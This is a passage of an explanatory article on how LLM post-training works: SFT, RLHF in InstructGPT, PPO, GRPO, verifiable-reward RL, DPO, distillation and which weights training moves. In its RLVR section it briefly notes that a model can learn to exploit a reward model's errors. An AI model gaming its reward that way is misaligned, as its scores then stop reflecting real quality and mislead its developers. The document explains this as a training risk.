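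The evidence also contradicts the hypothesis if it means that SFT can't add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and ran SFT on questions about them. On harder questions that required combining an event with another fact, the base model's accuracy rose from 12 to 37 percent. A version that had already had SFT on reasoning rose from 27 to 55 percent. They conclude that reasoning training helps a model learn new facts, but the two gains are nearly the same size, and the reasoning version was ahead from the start. Its lead was larger when the prompt included the event, with 71 percent accuracy compared with 34 percent for the base model.

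### How deep does the change go?

Researchers have also measured how much of the change a deliberately shallow adjustment can reproduce. A language model's last step is to multiply its final internal state by a matrix, which gives a score for each possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of Llama 2 base models except this matrix, which they trained to match the predictions of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's finished assistant. This training could change which words the models produced but not how they processed the text before that last step.

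| Test | Base model (7B) | New output layer only | Llama 2 Chat (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Across the 7B and 13B models, the new output layer recovered 58 percent of the improvement in maths and 78 percent of the improvement in truthfulness. It also eliminated unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests. The base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, and the new output layer almost eliminated those differences. It was less successful later in the answer. In one problem about the price of pastries, the adjusted model set out the calculation neatly but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model got the correct answer, 694.

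Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, so these results describe the two together. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues trained the 7B base model on LIMA's data, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 66 to 84 percent. Training a model to be helpful does not by itself train it to refuse, and the data's 13 examples of refusals were too few to teach that here.

Retraining only the output layer is also a narrow definition of "superficial", because a change can happen early in the network and still add no new information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this possibility in six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether statements, some of them negated, were true. A probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, could separate true from false statements almost perfectly in every model.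 Several base models did not use this information and answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

Post-training could also make answers worse, as it did on average when the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again did well on this task, but the models' answers were poor even before post-training. In two models with published checkpoints from each stage, the decline arose during SFT. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and traced the decline to the early layers. However, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest weight changes in the last layers. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to otherwise identical SFT data. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but it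 tended to label human chat messages as AI-written and AI chat messages as human-written.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Much of the dispute comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which Zhou and colleagues left undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with the length of a computer program. For a task T and a target score δ, the task's complexity given a model is

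C(T, δ | model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use the model

A program that solves 90 percent of school maths problems would have to be very long, since it would need to handle ordinary language as well as arithmetic. If it could use a pretrained model, it might only need a few instructions for doing so. The hypothesis is that a pretrained model shortens the program needed for many tasks in this way.

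Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones and measured their length. Some contained a prompt for the model, some contained training examples and ran SFT on them before answering, and some contained an adapter, which is a small set of additional weights. The programs used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The number of bits an example takes is therefore its next-token loss in different units, and examples close to what the model would write anyway take few bits.

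Before adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. The shortest useful programs used prompts, so they changed no weights. SFT on a subset of the data worked best at medium program lengths, and adapters worked best at the longest.

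This helps reconcile LIMA with the results of Raghavendra and colleagues. A small amount of information can produce a large improvement, while the last few points may require much more. Before post-training, the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Post-training had made the performance easy to reach, perhaps partly because it included GSM8K's training problems.

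The measurements show that a program of a given length is sufficient, but a shorter one may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also couldn't estimate how long a program would have to be without a model, and they set no limit for what counts as short.

The hypothesis still holds in a limited form. For many tasks, a pretrained model already contains most of what it needs, and a little extra information is enough to make it perform well. The claims that SFT changes only style, that it can't add facts, or that a few examples bring a model to its best performance are all too strong. A small amount of information can also change behaviour substantially, as the reversed judgments in Laubrock's experiment show.

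### Training on long reasoning traces

SFT now often uses reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The loss is the same, and it normally covers both the reasoning and the final answer, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The data is very different from LIMA's, because a stronger model usually writes the traces and they can be extremely long. The scientific examples in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) average 37,000 tokens, so about 20 of them contain as much text as LIMA's whole dataset.

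With traces this long, format and ability are hard to separate. A model that writes down intermediate results can use them in later steps, so learning to write longer answers can improve its accuracy even if it learns no new mathematics. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this point to extend the superficial alignment hypothesis, arguing that a few examples can bring out advanced reasoning if the model learned the relevant mathematics in pretraining and has room to reason at length. They selected 817 problems that strong models often failed to solve, out of tens of millions, and trained a model on detailed solutions. It solved 57.1 percent of problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. An earlier model trained on about a hundred times as many examples solved 6.5 percent, but the two datasets also differed in the difficulty of the problems and the quality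 of the solutions.

Other results suggest that more traces still help. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran over 1,000 experiments on how to choose traces, then trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 1.2 million of them. It outperformed versions trained on small selected datasets, including LIMO's. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) tries to explain the conflict by arguing that small sets suit problems a model can nearly solve already, while harder problems need more data. One of its examples is weak evidence, because the model scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024 after training on 1,000 traces and 53.3 percent after 59,000, a difference of one problem out of 30. The figures for the hardest questions are more convincing, with accuracy rising from 35.4 to 52.1 percent as examples increased from 2,000 to 10,000.

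The number of passes over the data matters as well. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the Olmo 3 7B base model for 51,200 updates on one trace at a time. They compared many different traces with fewer traces repeated more often, and averaged the results over two years of AIME and a graduate-level science test:

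| Traces | Passes | Accuracy | Training tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 75.7% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 84.1% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 98.0% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 100% |

Accuracy levelled off once the model had nearly memorised its training data. Much of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, because an unfinished answer scores zero. Only 24 percent of answers finished within the limit after one pass, compared with about 89 percent after 32. Too much repetition can also lower accuracy. The smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1 percent after eight passes and fell to 12.4 percent after 128.

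Whether the traces are correct seems to matter little. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model only on traces with wrong final answers, and it did about as well as a model trained on correct ones. The wrong traces may have come from harder problems, which could have made up for the errors. Guha and colleagues found no significant benefit from filtering out bad answers. Yu and colleagues describe experiments in which scrambling the order of the reasoning did more harm than corrupting its content. These results suggest that models learn a way of working from the traces more than they learn the particular solutions.

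Small models can pick up the length of the traces without the benefits. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT made a 3-billion-weight model verbose and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. Mistral reduced the problem by training the model to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that appears in a trace.

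For many developers, SFT on traces is mainly preparation for RL, and the model that performs best after SFT isn't always the best starting point for RL. Yu and colleagues report that earlier SFT checkpoints can lead to better results after RL than later ones. This is probably because longer SFT makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves fewer alternatives for RL to reinforce.

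## What does reinforcement learning change?

RL scores answers that the model has written, so developers can train it on judgements such as "this answer is better than that one" or "this answer is correct" without writing a good answer themselves. The drawback is that RL trains the model only on its own answers.

### InstructGPT: demonstrations, rankings and RL

GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion weights, was awkward to use. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it continued with three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which did write the story. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote and compared answers in the first two of three steps:

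| Step | Training prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | An example answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers to each prompt |
| RL | 31,144 | Nothing |

The contractors wrote most of the SFT prompts as well as the answers. Most of the reward model prompts, and all of the RL prompts, came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT.

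The first step was ordinary SFT on GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights. Judging by their loss on unseen examples, the models were overfitting after one pass over the training data. But people's ratings of their answers kept improving with more passes, so OpenAI trained them for 16. Zhou and colleagues later saw the same mismatch between loss and quality with LIMA.

In the second step, OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. It was a language model with 6 billion weights and a new output layer that gives a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. For each pair of answers, the loss is

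loss = −log σ(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the better answer scores one point higher, the reward model gives a 73 percent chance that a person would prefer it, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the chance is 27 percent and the loss is 1.31. Training pushes the two scores apart, and the push is strongest for pairs in the wrong order.

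A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each answer appeared in many pairs. OpenAI solved this by putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same gradient step. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the example answers written by contractors averaged zero.

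The reward model only approximates the judgement of a few dozen contractors. To test how closely, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of it on some contractors' rankings and measured how well they predicted the other contractors' choices. These versions were right 69.6 percent of the time, almost as often as two contractors agreed with each other (about 73 percent).

The third step was RL. The model wrote 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt, and the reward model scored them. OpenAI updated the weights with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one batch of answers can move a model. It also subtracted a penalty from the reward at every token:

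penalty = β × log[π(token) / π_SFT(token)], with β = 0.02

Here π is the model in training and π_SFT is a frozen copy of the SFT model. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the penalty for producing that token is 0.02 × 0.69 = 0.014 points. A hundred such tokens bring the penalty to 1.4 points, which is large given that an answer with a one-point lead has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Averaged over the model's answers, the total penalty is β × KL(current model‖SFT model). It keeps the model away from unusual answers that the reward model might score too highly.

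### Three kinds of signal in one objective

RL damaged some of the abilities GPT-3 had learned in pretraining. OpenAI therefore added a third term to the objective, which in full is to maximise

average over sampled answers of [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average over pretraining texts of log π(text)

The reward r reflects the contractors' rankings. The penalty keeps the model close to what it learned from their example answers. The last term is the ordinary next-token objective on GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues call the version without this term (γ = 0) PPO, and the version with γ = 27.8 PPO-ptx. The name InstructGPT usually refers to PPO-ptx. For each sampled answer, OpenAI drew eight pretraining texts and added the reinforcement learning and pretraining gradients together before updating the weights.

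InstructGPT therefore combined all three methods. SFT on example answers got the model to respond like an assistant, so its samples were worth comparing. RL on rankings then improved those responses. Replaying raw text, as in continual pretraining, preserved abilities that customer prompts seldom exercised. The SFT model from which RL started had also been trained with 10 percent pretraining text in its data, and had made only two passes over the examples. Replay doubled the length of the RL run, but training the largest InstructGPT model still took less than 2 percent of the compute used for GPT-3.

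### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many weights. They preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, which favoured InstructGPT, but the results were much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The small model was better at doing what people asked, though the comparison doesn't show that it knew more.

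SFT alone beat GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt, and RL improved on SFT. The improvement was largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 175-billion-weight GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 25 percent of the time, the SFT model 27 percent, the PPO model 75 percent and PPO-ptx 69 percent. The PPO model's lead depended partly on the prompt. When instructed to answer "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the model gave truthful answers 88 percent of the time, but answers that were both truthful and informative only 38 percent of the time.

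The model also picked up unwanted habits, such as hedging when the answer was clear. Asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it gave a long reply about unpredictable factors, although the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model learned to give hedged answers high scores.

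On standard tests, RL without replay did considerable damage. These are the scores of the 175-billion-weight models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with simple reasoning (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
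| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Replay recovered most of the losses. Without worked examples, the recovery was less complete, and PPO-ptx scored 59.9 on SQuADv2 compared with GPT-3's 64.3.

OpenAI also tried a stronger KL penalty instead of replay. It raised β to 2, a hundred times the usual value, for the 1.3-billion-weight model and measured drift from GPT-3 itself. The reward dropped sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't recover. The likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customer prompts, so it has little direct effect on how the model handles other kinds of text. People rated the model poorly both at β = 2 and with no penalty, so some penalty was still useful.

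### The policy gradient

RL tries to raise the average score of the model's answers. For one prompt x, with R(y) as the score of answer y, this average is

J = sum over all answers y of π(y | x) × R(y)

Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the scores, so

gradient of J = sum over y of R(y) × gradient of π(y | x)

There are far too many possible answers to calculate this sum. However, the gradient of log π equals the gradient of π divided by π, which means that the gradient of π is π times the gradient of log π. Substituting this gives

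gradient of J = sum over y of π(y | x) × R(y) × gradient of log π(y | x)

Each answer's term is now multiplied by its own probability, so the sum is an average over answers sampled from the model, and a small sample is enough to estimate it. The result is the update rule that all three routes share, with the score as the multiplier. This rule doesn't require the gradient of the score, so the score can come from a person, a program or another model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives the same derivation for longer interactions.

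The derivation also explains why RL can directly reinforce only sampled answers: an answer that is never sampled adds nothing to the estimate. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, a group of eight answers has a 7.7 percent chance of containing a correct one. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.08 percent. SFT doesn't have this limit, because the dataset supplies the answer. RL can still make an unsampled answer more likely indirectly, since all answers depend on the same weights and the probability taken from a bad answer has to go elsewhere. But these changes may not be improvements, because the unsampled answers were never scored.

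The update relies on fair sampling, so interrupting the machines that generate answers can bias it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two large models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes how other jobs or hardware faults sometimes cause such interruptions. If the software restarted unfinished answers from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to finish, and the model would learn to write shorter ones. DeepSeek's software therefore saves each token as the model produces it and resumes from the last saved token.

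### Baselines and clipping

The raw score works as a multiplier, but it makes the estimate very noisy. In the toy model with one weight and two equally likely answers, "yes" might score 11 and "no" 10. Sampling "yes" then gives an estimated gradient of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and sampling "no" gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average, 0.25, is correct, but each estimate is at least 20 times too large in magnitude, and half of them have the wrong sign.

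Multiplying by the advantage, with a baseline of 10.5, fixes this. "Yes" gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and "no" gives −0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample produces the correct step. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer never changes the average step, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to one.

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from the part of the answer written so far, so each token can have its own advantage. InstructGPT's value model had 6 billion weights and started as a copy of the reward model.

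PPO also has to deal with slightly outdated answers. OpenAI generated 512 answers at a time, split them into eight groups and updated the weights after each group. By the last group, the model had already changed seven times since it wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model produced it. For each token, it maximises the smaller of two quantities:

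ρ × advantage, and (ρ limited to between 0.8 and 1.2) × advantage

Suppose a token with a positive advantage started with a probability of 0.30. Once its probability rises above 0.36, the second quantity is smaller and no longer changes with ρ, so the token contributes no gradient. If earlier updates have lowered its probability below 0.24, the first quantity is smaller and the token still gets its full push upwards. If the advantage is negative, the push downwards stops once the probability falls below 0.24. Olmo 3's training uses a variant of this rule, with limits of 20 and 27 percent.

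### From reward models to automatic checks

OpenAI's version of PPO needs four networks: the model being trained, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the value model with the group-average baseline that Olmo 3 also used.

GRPO is a way of calculating updates, while RLVR means getting the scores from automatic checks, though people often mention the two together. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with scores from a trained reward model, which graded 64 answers to each of about 144,000 maths questions. Ai2 coined the term RLVR later in 2024 for its Tülu 3 models, according to the RLHF Book.

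An automatic check can be simple. To grade maths tests, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses a program that finds the final answer in a marked box, rounds numbers where necessary and compares the result with the known solution. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used similar checks as rewards, first to train R1-Zero, an experimental version with no SFT. R1-Zero's rewards came only from rules that tested whether an answer was correct and in the right format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for training at this scale because a model can learn to exploit their errors. For the final stage of training R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward model for helpfulness and safety, which simple rules can't measure.

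With a check that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO calculates

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses this form. Suppose two of eight answers are correct:

- The mean is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433.
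- Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

The advantages add up to zero, since the two correct answers total +3.46 and the six wrong ones −3.46. Some software divides by seven instead of eight when calculating the variance, which gives +1.62 for each correct answer and −0.54 for each wrong one. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this convention is one of several choices that affect the estimate.

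As in Olmo 3's training, the model learns nothing about a question when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, because every score equals the mean. The standard deviation is then also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A KL penalty, if the training includes one, can still move the weights, but only back towards the starting model.

Such groups are common when questions are too easy or too hard. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance that eight answers are all right or all wrong is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 10 percent for p = 0.25, 66 percent for p = 0.95 and 92 percent for p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, using 64 answers instead of eight would lower the chance to 53 percent, but generating them would take eight times as much computation. RLVR therefore works best on questions the model sometimes gets right.

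### Problems with group scores

In basic GRPO, every token in an answer has the same advantage. Training on a correct answer therefore reinforces any faulty steps in it, and training on an answer that is wrong because of one slip at the end lowers the probability of the good reasoning before it. Over many samples these errors partly cancel out, because good steps appear more often in correct answers. *DeepSeekMath* reports better results from scoring each reasoning step separately, but this requires a reward model that can judge steps.

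GRPO also originally divided each answer's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −0.58, each token of a 100-token answer gets a push of −0.0058, while each token of a 1,000-token answer gets −0.00058. Long wrong answers therefore get a smaller penalty per token, which can make a model's answers longer without making them better. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Lambert points out that without the division by the standard deviation, a hard question that only one of the sampled answers solves has less influence, and such questions may be the most useful ones to learn from.

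Two comparisons in *DeepSeekMath*, both on a model with 1.3 billion weights, help show what RL adds to SFT. The first compared two versions of rejection sampling, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers. One version used answers from the starting model, and the other used fresh answers from the current model throughout training. They did about equally well at first, but fresh answers worked clearly better once the model had moved away from its starting point. In the second comparison, GRPO outperformed rejection sampling with fresh answers. Rejection sampling gives every correct answer the same positive multiplier and ignores wrong ones, while GRPO gives bad answers negative multipliers, which make them less likely. GRPO's reward model also gave graded scores, so the negative multipliers may not account for the whole difference.

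Many developers who use RLVR leave out the KL penalty. The usual explanation is that a check against a known solution is harder to exploit than a reward model that approximates people's preferences. Lambert largely agrees with this in *Q&A 3*, a 2026 lecture on training recipes. DeepSeek kept a penalty in R1's objective, while the report on Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 doesn't mention one.

### DPO: preference pairs without sampling

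DPO trains the model directly on the kind of preference pairs that InstructGPT's reward model learned from. As UC Berkeley's *Post-training* (2026), a set of lecture slides, shows, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × log[π(better) / π_SFT(better)] − β × log[π(worse) / π_SFT(worse)])

This is the reward model's loss, with each score replaced by how much more likely the answer has become since SFT, measured on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by β. In each step, the software calculates the probability of both written answers under the current model and under a frozen copy of the SFT model, then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The two models are identical at the start, so the difference inside σ is zero. With β = 0.1, once the better answer's log-probability has risen by 5 and the worse one's has fallen by 5, the difference is 1 and the update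 is about half as strong as it was at the start. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it can fall even while the better answer becomes less likely, as long as the worse one's log-probability drops further.

DPO still needs answers to train on, but developers can collect them once and reuse them, which makes it much simpler to run than PPO. A fixed set of answers becomes less typical of the model as training goes on, which is the same weakness that rejection sampling showed in *DeepSeekMath*. DPO spread quickly from late 2023, after developers found that it needed a very low learning rate. Meta used it instead of RL for Llama 3, in repeated rounds that also included SFT and new reward models.

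### What developers use in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* describes training that combines most of these methods. DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist for each area, such as maths or coding, using SFT and then RL with GRPO. It also trains separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort. Their training differs in how heavily the reward penalizes long answers and how much text the model can use, so RL controls how long the model reasons.

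Rules and test cases score answers that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced reward models that output only a number with the model being trained, which reasons about each answer using written criteria before scoring it. RL improves the model's judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. However, because the same weights produce and score the answers, a mistaken belief could affect both the answers and their scores.

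DeepSeek then combines more than ten specialists into one final model. For earlier models it did this with a further RL stage that mixed all the tasks, but it has replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes its own answers, and training brings its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the relevant specialist, or teacher. The loss is

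loss = sum over teachers of (teacher's weight × KL(student‖teacher))

On-policy distillation combines features of SFT and RL. The student generates the text, as in RL, but the teacher provides a target for every token, so the student gets far more information than it would from one score per answer. A simple version uses the RL update, with log[π_teacher(token) / π_student(token)] as each token's advantage. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.25 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.61. DeepSeek found this version noisy and often unstable, so it instead compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries.

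Other developers have adopted similar recipes. According to Lambert, Xiaomi merged specialist models in the same way to make MiMo-V2-Flash, while NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 with RL on one subject at a time, using on-policy distillation along the way. He thinks SFT is still the foundation because it uses compute very efficiently, and that RL then teaches the model to handle harder problems and the software in which people will use it.

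## Which weights move, and how far?

In 2025, researchers compared published models before and after training and reported that SFT changes nearly every weight, while RL leaves most of them unchanged. According to later measurements, much of this difference comes from how computers round stored numbers and from the small learning rates that RL requires. SFT still usually moves the weights farther than RL does, and it may also move them in different directions. There is much less evidence about continual pretraining.

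### Unchanged weights after RL

Update sparsity is the share of stored weights that a training stage leaves unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports it for ten published models trained with seven RL algorithms. RL left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15 percent for SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL without any SFT.

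The changed weights were spread throughout the models, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix. But the layer normalisation weights, small sets that rescale the numbers passing between layers, hardly changed.

To test whether the unchanged weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with RL and noted which weights had changed. They then restarted from the same point with the same data and allowed only those weights to move. The restricted model solved 72.2 percent of a set of maths problems, compared with 69.8 percent for the ordinary one. A similar test with DPO gave averages of 41.9 and 40.3 percent, respectively. In both tests, every final weight in the restricted model was within 0.0001 of its value in the ordinary one. That is a loose standard, because moving a weight that far takes about 200 full steps in one direction at the learning rate they used, so the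 test scores are better evidence that the restricted training worked.

RL is not necessary for sparse updates. Six of the ten models came from DPO or similar methods that learn from a fixed set of answers, and SFT on a model's own filtered answers was sparse too:

| Training | Is the text close to what the model would write? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
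| The same, with fresh answers in each round | Yes | 69.4% |
| DPO on a model prepared with SFT (Llama 3.1 8B) | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO on unfamiliar answers (Zephyr 7B) | No | 7.7% |
| Ordinary SFT (Llama 3.1 8B) | No | 6.8% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that many weights stay unchanged mainly because the training text is close to what the model itself would write. A KL penalty made almost no difference in their tests; 69.8 percent of weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it. But the rows of the table come from different models and recipes, which can also differ in learning rate and training length.

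### How rounding hides small changes

Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 0.0156 and 0.0313, it can represent 128 values, spaced 0.000122 apart. A stored weight near 0.02 has to move by half that gap, about 0.00006, before it rounds to a different value.

RL steps are much smaller. Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so each step is about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. At an RL learning rate of 0.000001, our weight needs about 61 steps in the same direction to reach the next stored value. If the steps go back and forth at random, their net effect grows only with the square root of their number. After 1,280 steps, the weight will typically have drifted by 0.000036, too little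 to change its stored value. At a typical SFT learning rate of 0.00005, two steps in the same direction are enough to change it.

Training software often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to lower precision each time the model runs. Small steps can then add up in the 32-bit copy until the rounded value changes. Without that copy, steps too small to change the rounded value are lost.

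Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in five models during RL. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 percent of the rounded weights stayed the same. The size of the weights explains most of this. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a single step is usually too small to change the rounded value of any weight larger than about 0.0008, and 95 to 98 percent of the weights are larger than that. The share that stays the same over a whole run is lower than 99 percent, because different weights change at different steps.

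Even when the model learned from answers it had generated up to 31 steps earlier, more than 98.5 percent of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step. This doesn't rule out an effect of on-policy text, since a model changes little in 31 small steps.

Two direct tests support the rounding explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training with 32-bit weights. The models performed equally well, and the sparsity disappeared. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate instead, and most of the sparsity disappeared. RL therefore makes tiny changes almost everywhere in the network, most of them hidden by rounding, rather than training a small part and leaving the rest untouched.

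Rounding also affects how researchers should count. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so real changes went uncounted. With a much stricter tolerance, one model's sparsity fell from 96.0 to 71.8 percent, although others hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same:

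| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT on reasoning traces | 2.8% |
| The resulting model | RL on maths | 53.8% |
| The same model | A much longer RL run on mixed tasks | 38.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT on maths and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting model | RL on maths and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | SFT on maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | RL on maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | RL on maths | 91.7% |

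Across the models Zhu and colleagues measured, RL left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 percent. The gap is real in bfloat16, but its size depends on how long training runs and how unchanged weights are counted. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the older tolerance and found 77.4 percent of weights unchanged in an RL model for which Zhu and colleagues had reported 53.8 percent. *Sparsity Curse* also lists an SFT model with 60.4 percent of its weights unchanged and an RL model with only 46.5 percent, so the share of unchanged weights isn't a reliable way to tell which method a developer used.

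Sparsity is still useful in practice because people run the rounded weights. During RL, the machines that generate answers need a new copy of the model after every update. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the rounded weights that have changed, which reduces the transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. The receiving machine reconstructs the rounded model exactly.

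### The size of the changes

The number of weights that changed doesn't show how far they moved. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) measured the distance. They trained OLMo 2 7B Instruct on the same maths questions in two ways, using SFT on answers from DeepSeek R1 and GRPO on the model's own answers. For each weight matrix, they squared the changes, added them up and took the square root, then adjusted the result so that matrices could be compared. SFT produced much larger changes than GRPO.

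But SFT also had a learning rate of 0.00005, fifty times the rate for GRPO. This gap is normal, and Olmo 3 Think's peak rates for SFT and RL differ by the same factor. Rajani and colleagues tried raising GRPO's rate, but training became unstable and the model ended up worse than it started. Their result therefore describes the two methods as developers use them, and can't show whether the SFT loss would move the weights farther than the GRPO loss at the same learning rate.

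Both methods changed the query and key weights most, especially in the middle layers. These weights determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws information from, while its value and output weights determine what information it passes on. SFT also made large changes to the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. Rajani and colleagues suspected that this was why SFT did more damage to the model's general knowledge, so they tested the idea by freezing those blocks. The model then scored better on one set of difficult science questions but poorly on other knowledge tests. When they trained only the query and key weights, the model got worse at maths than it had been before training, so the weights that change most are evidently not the only ones that matter.

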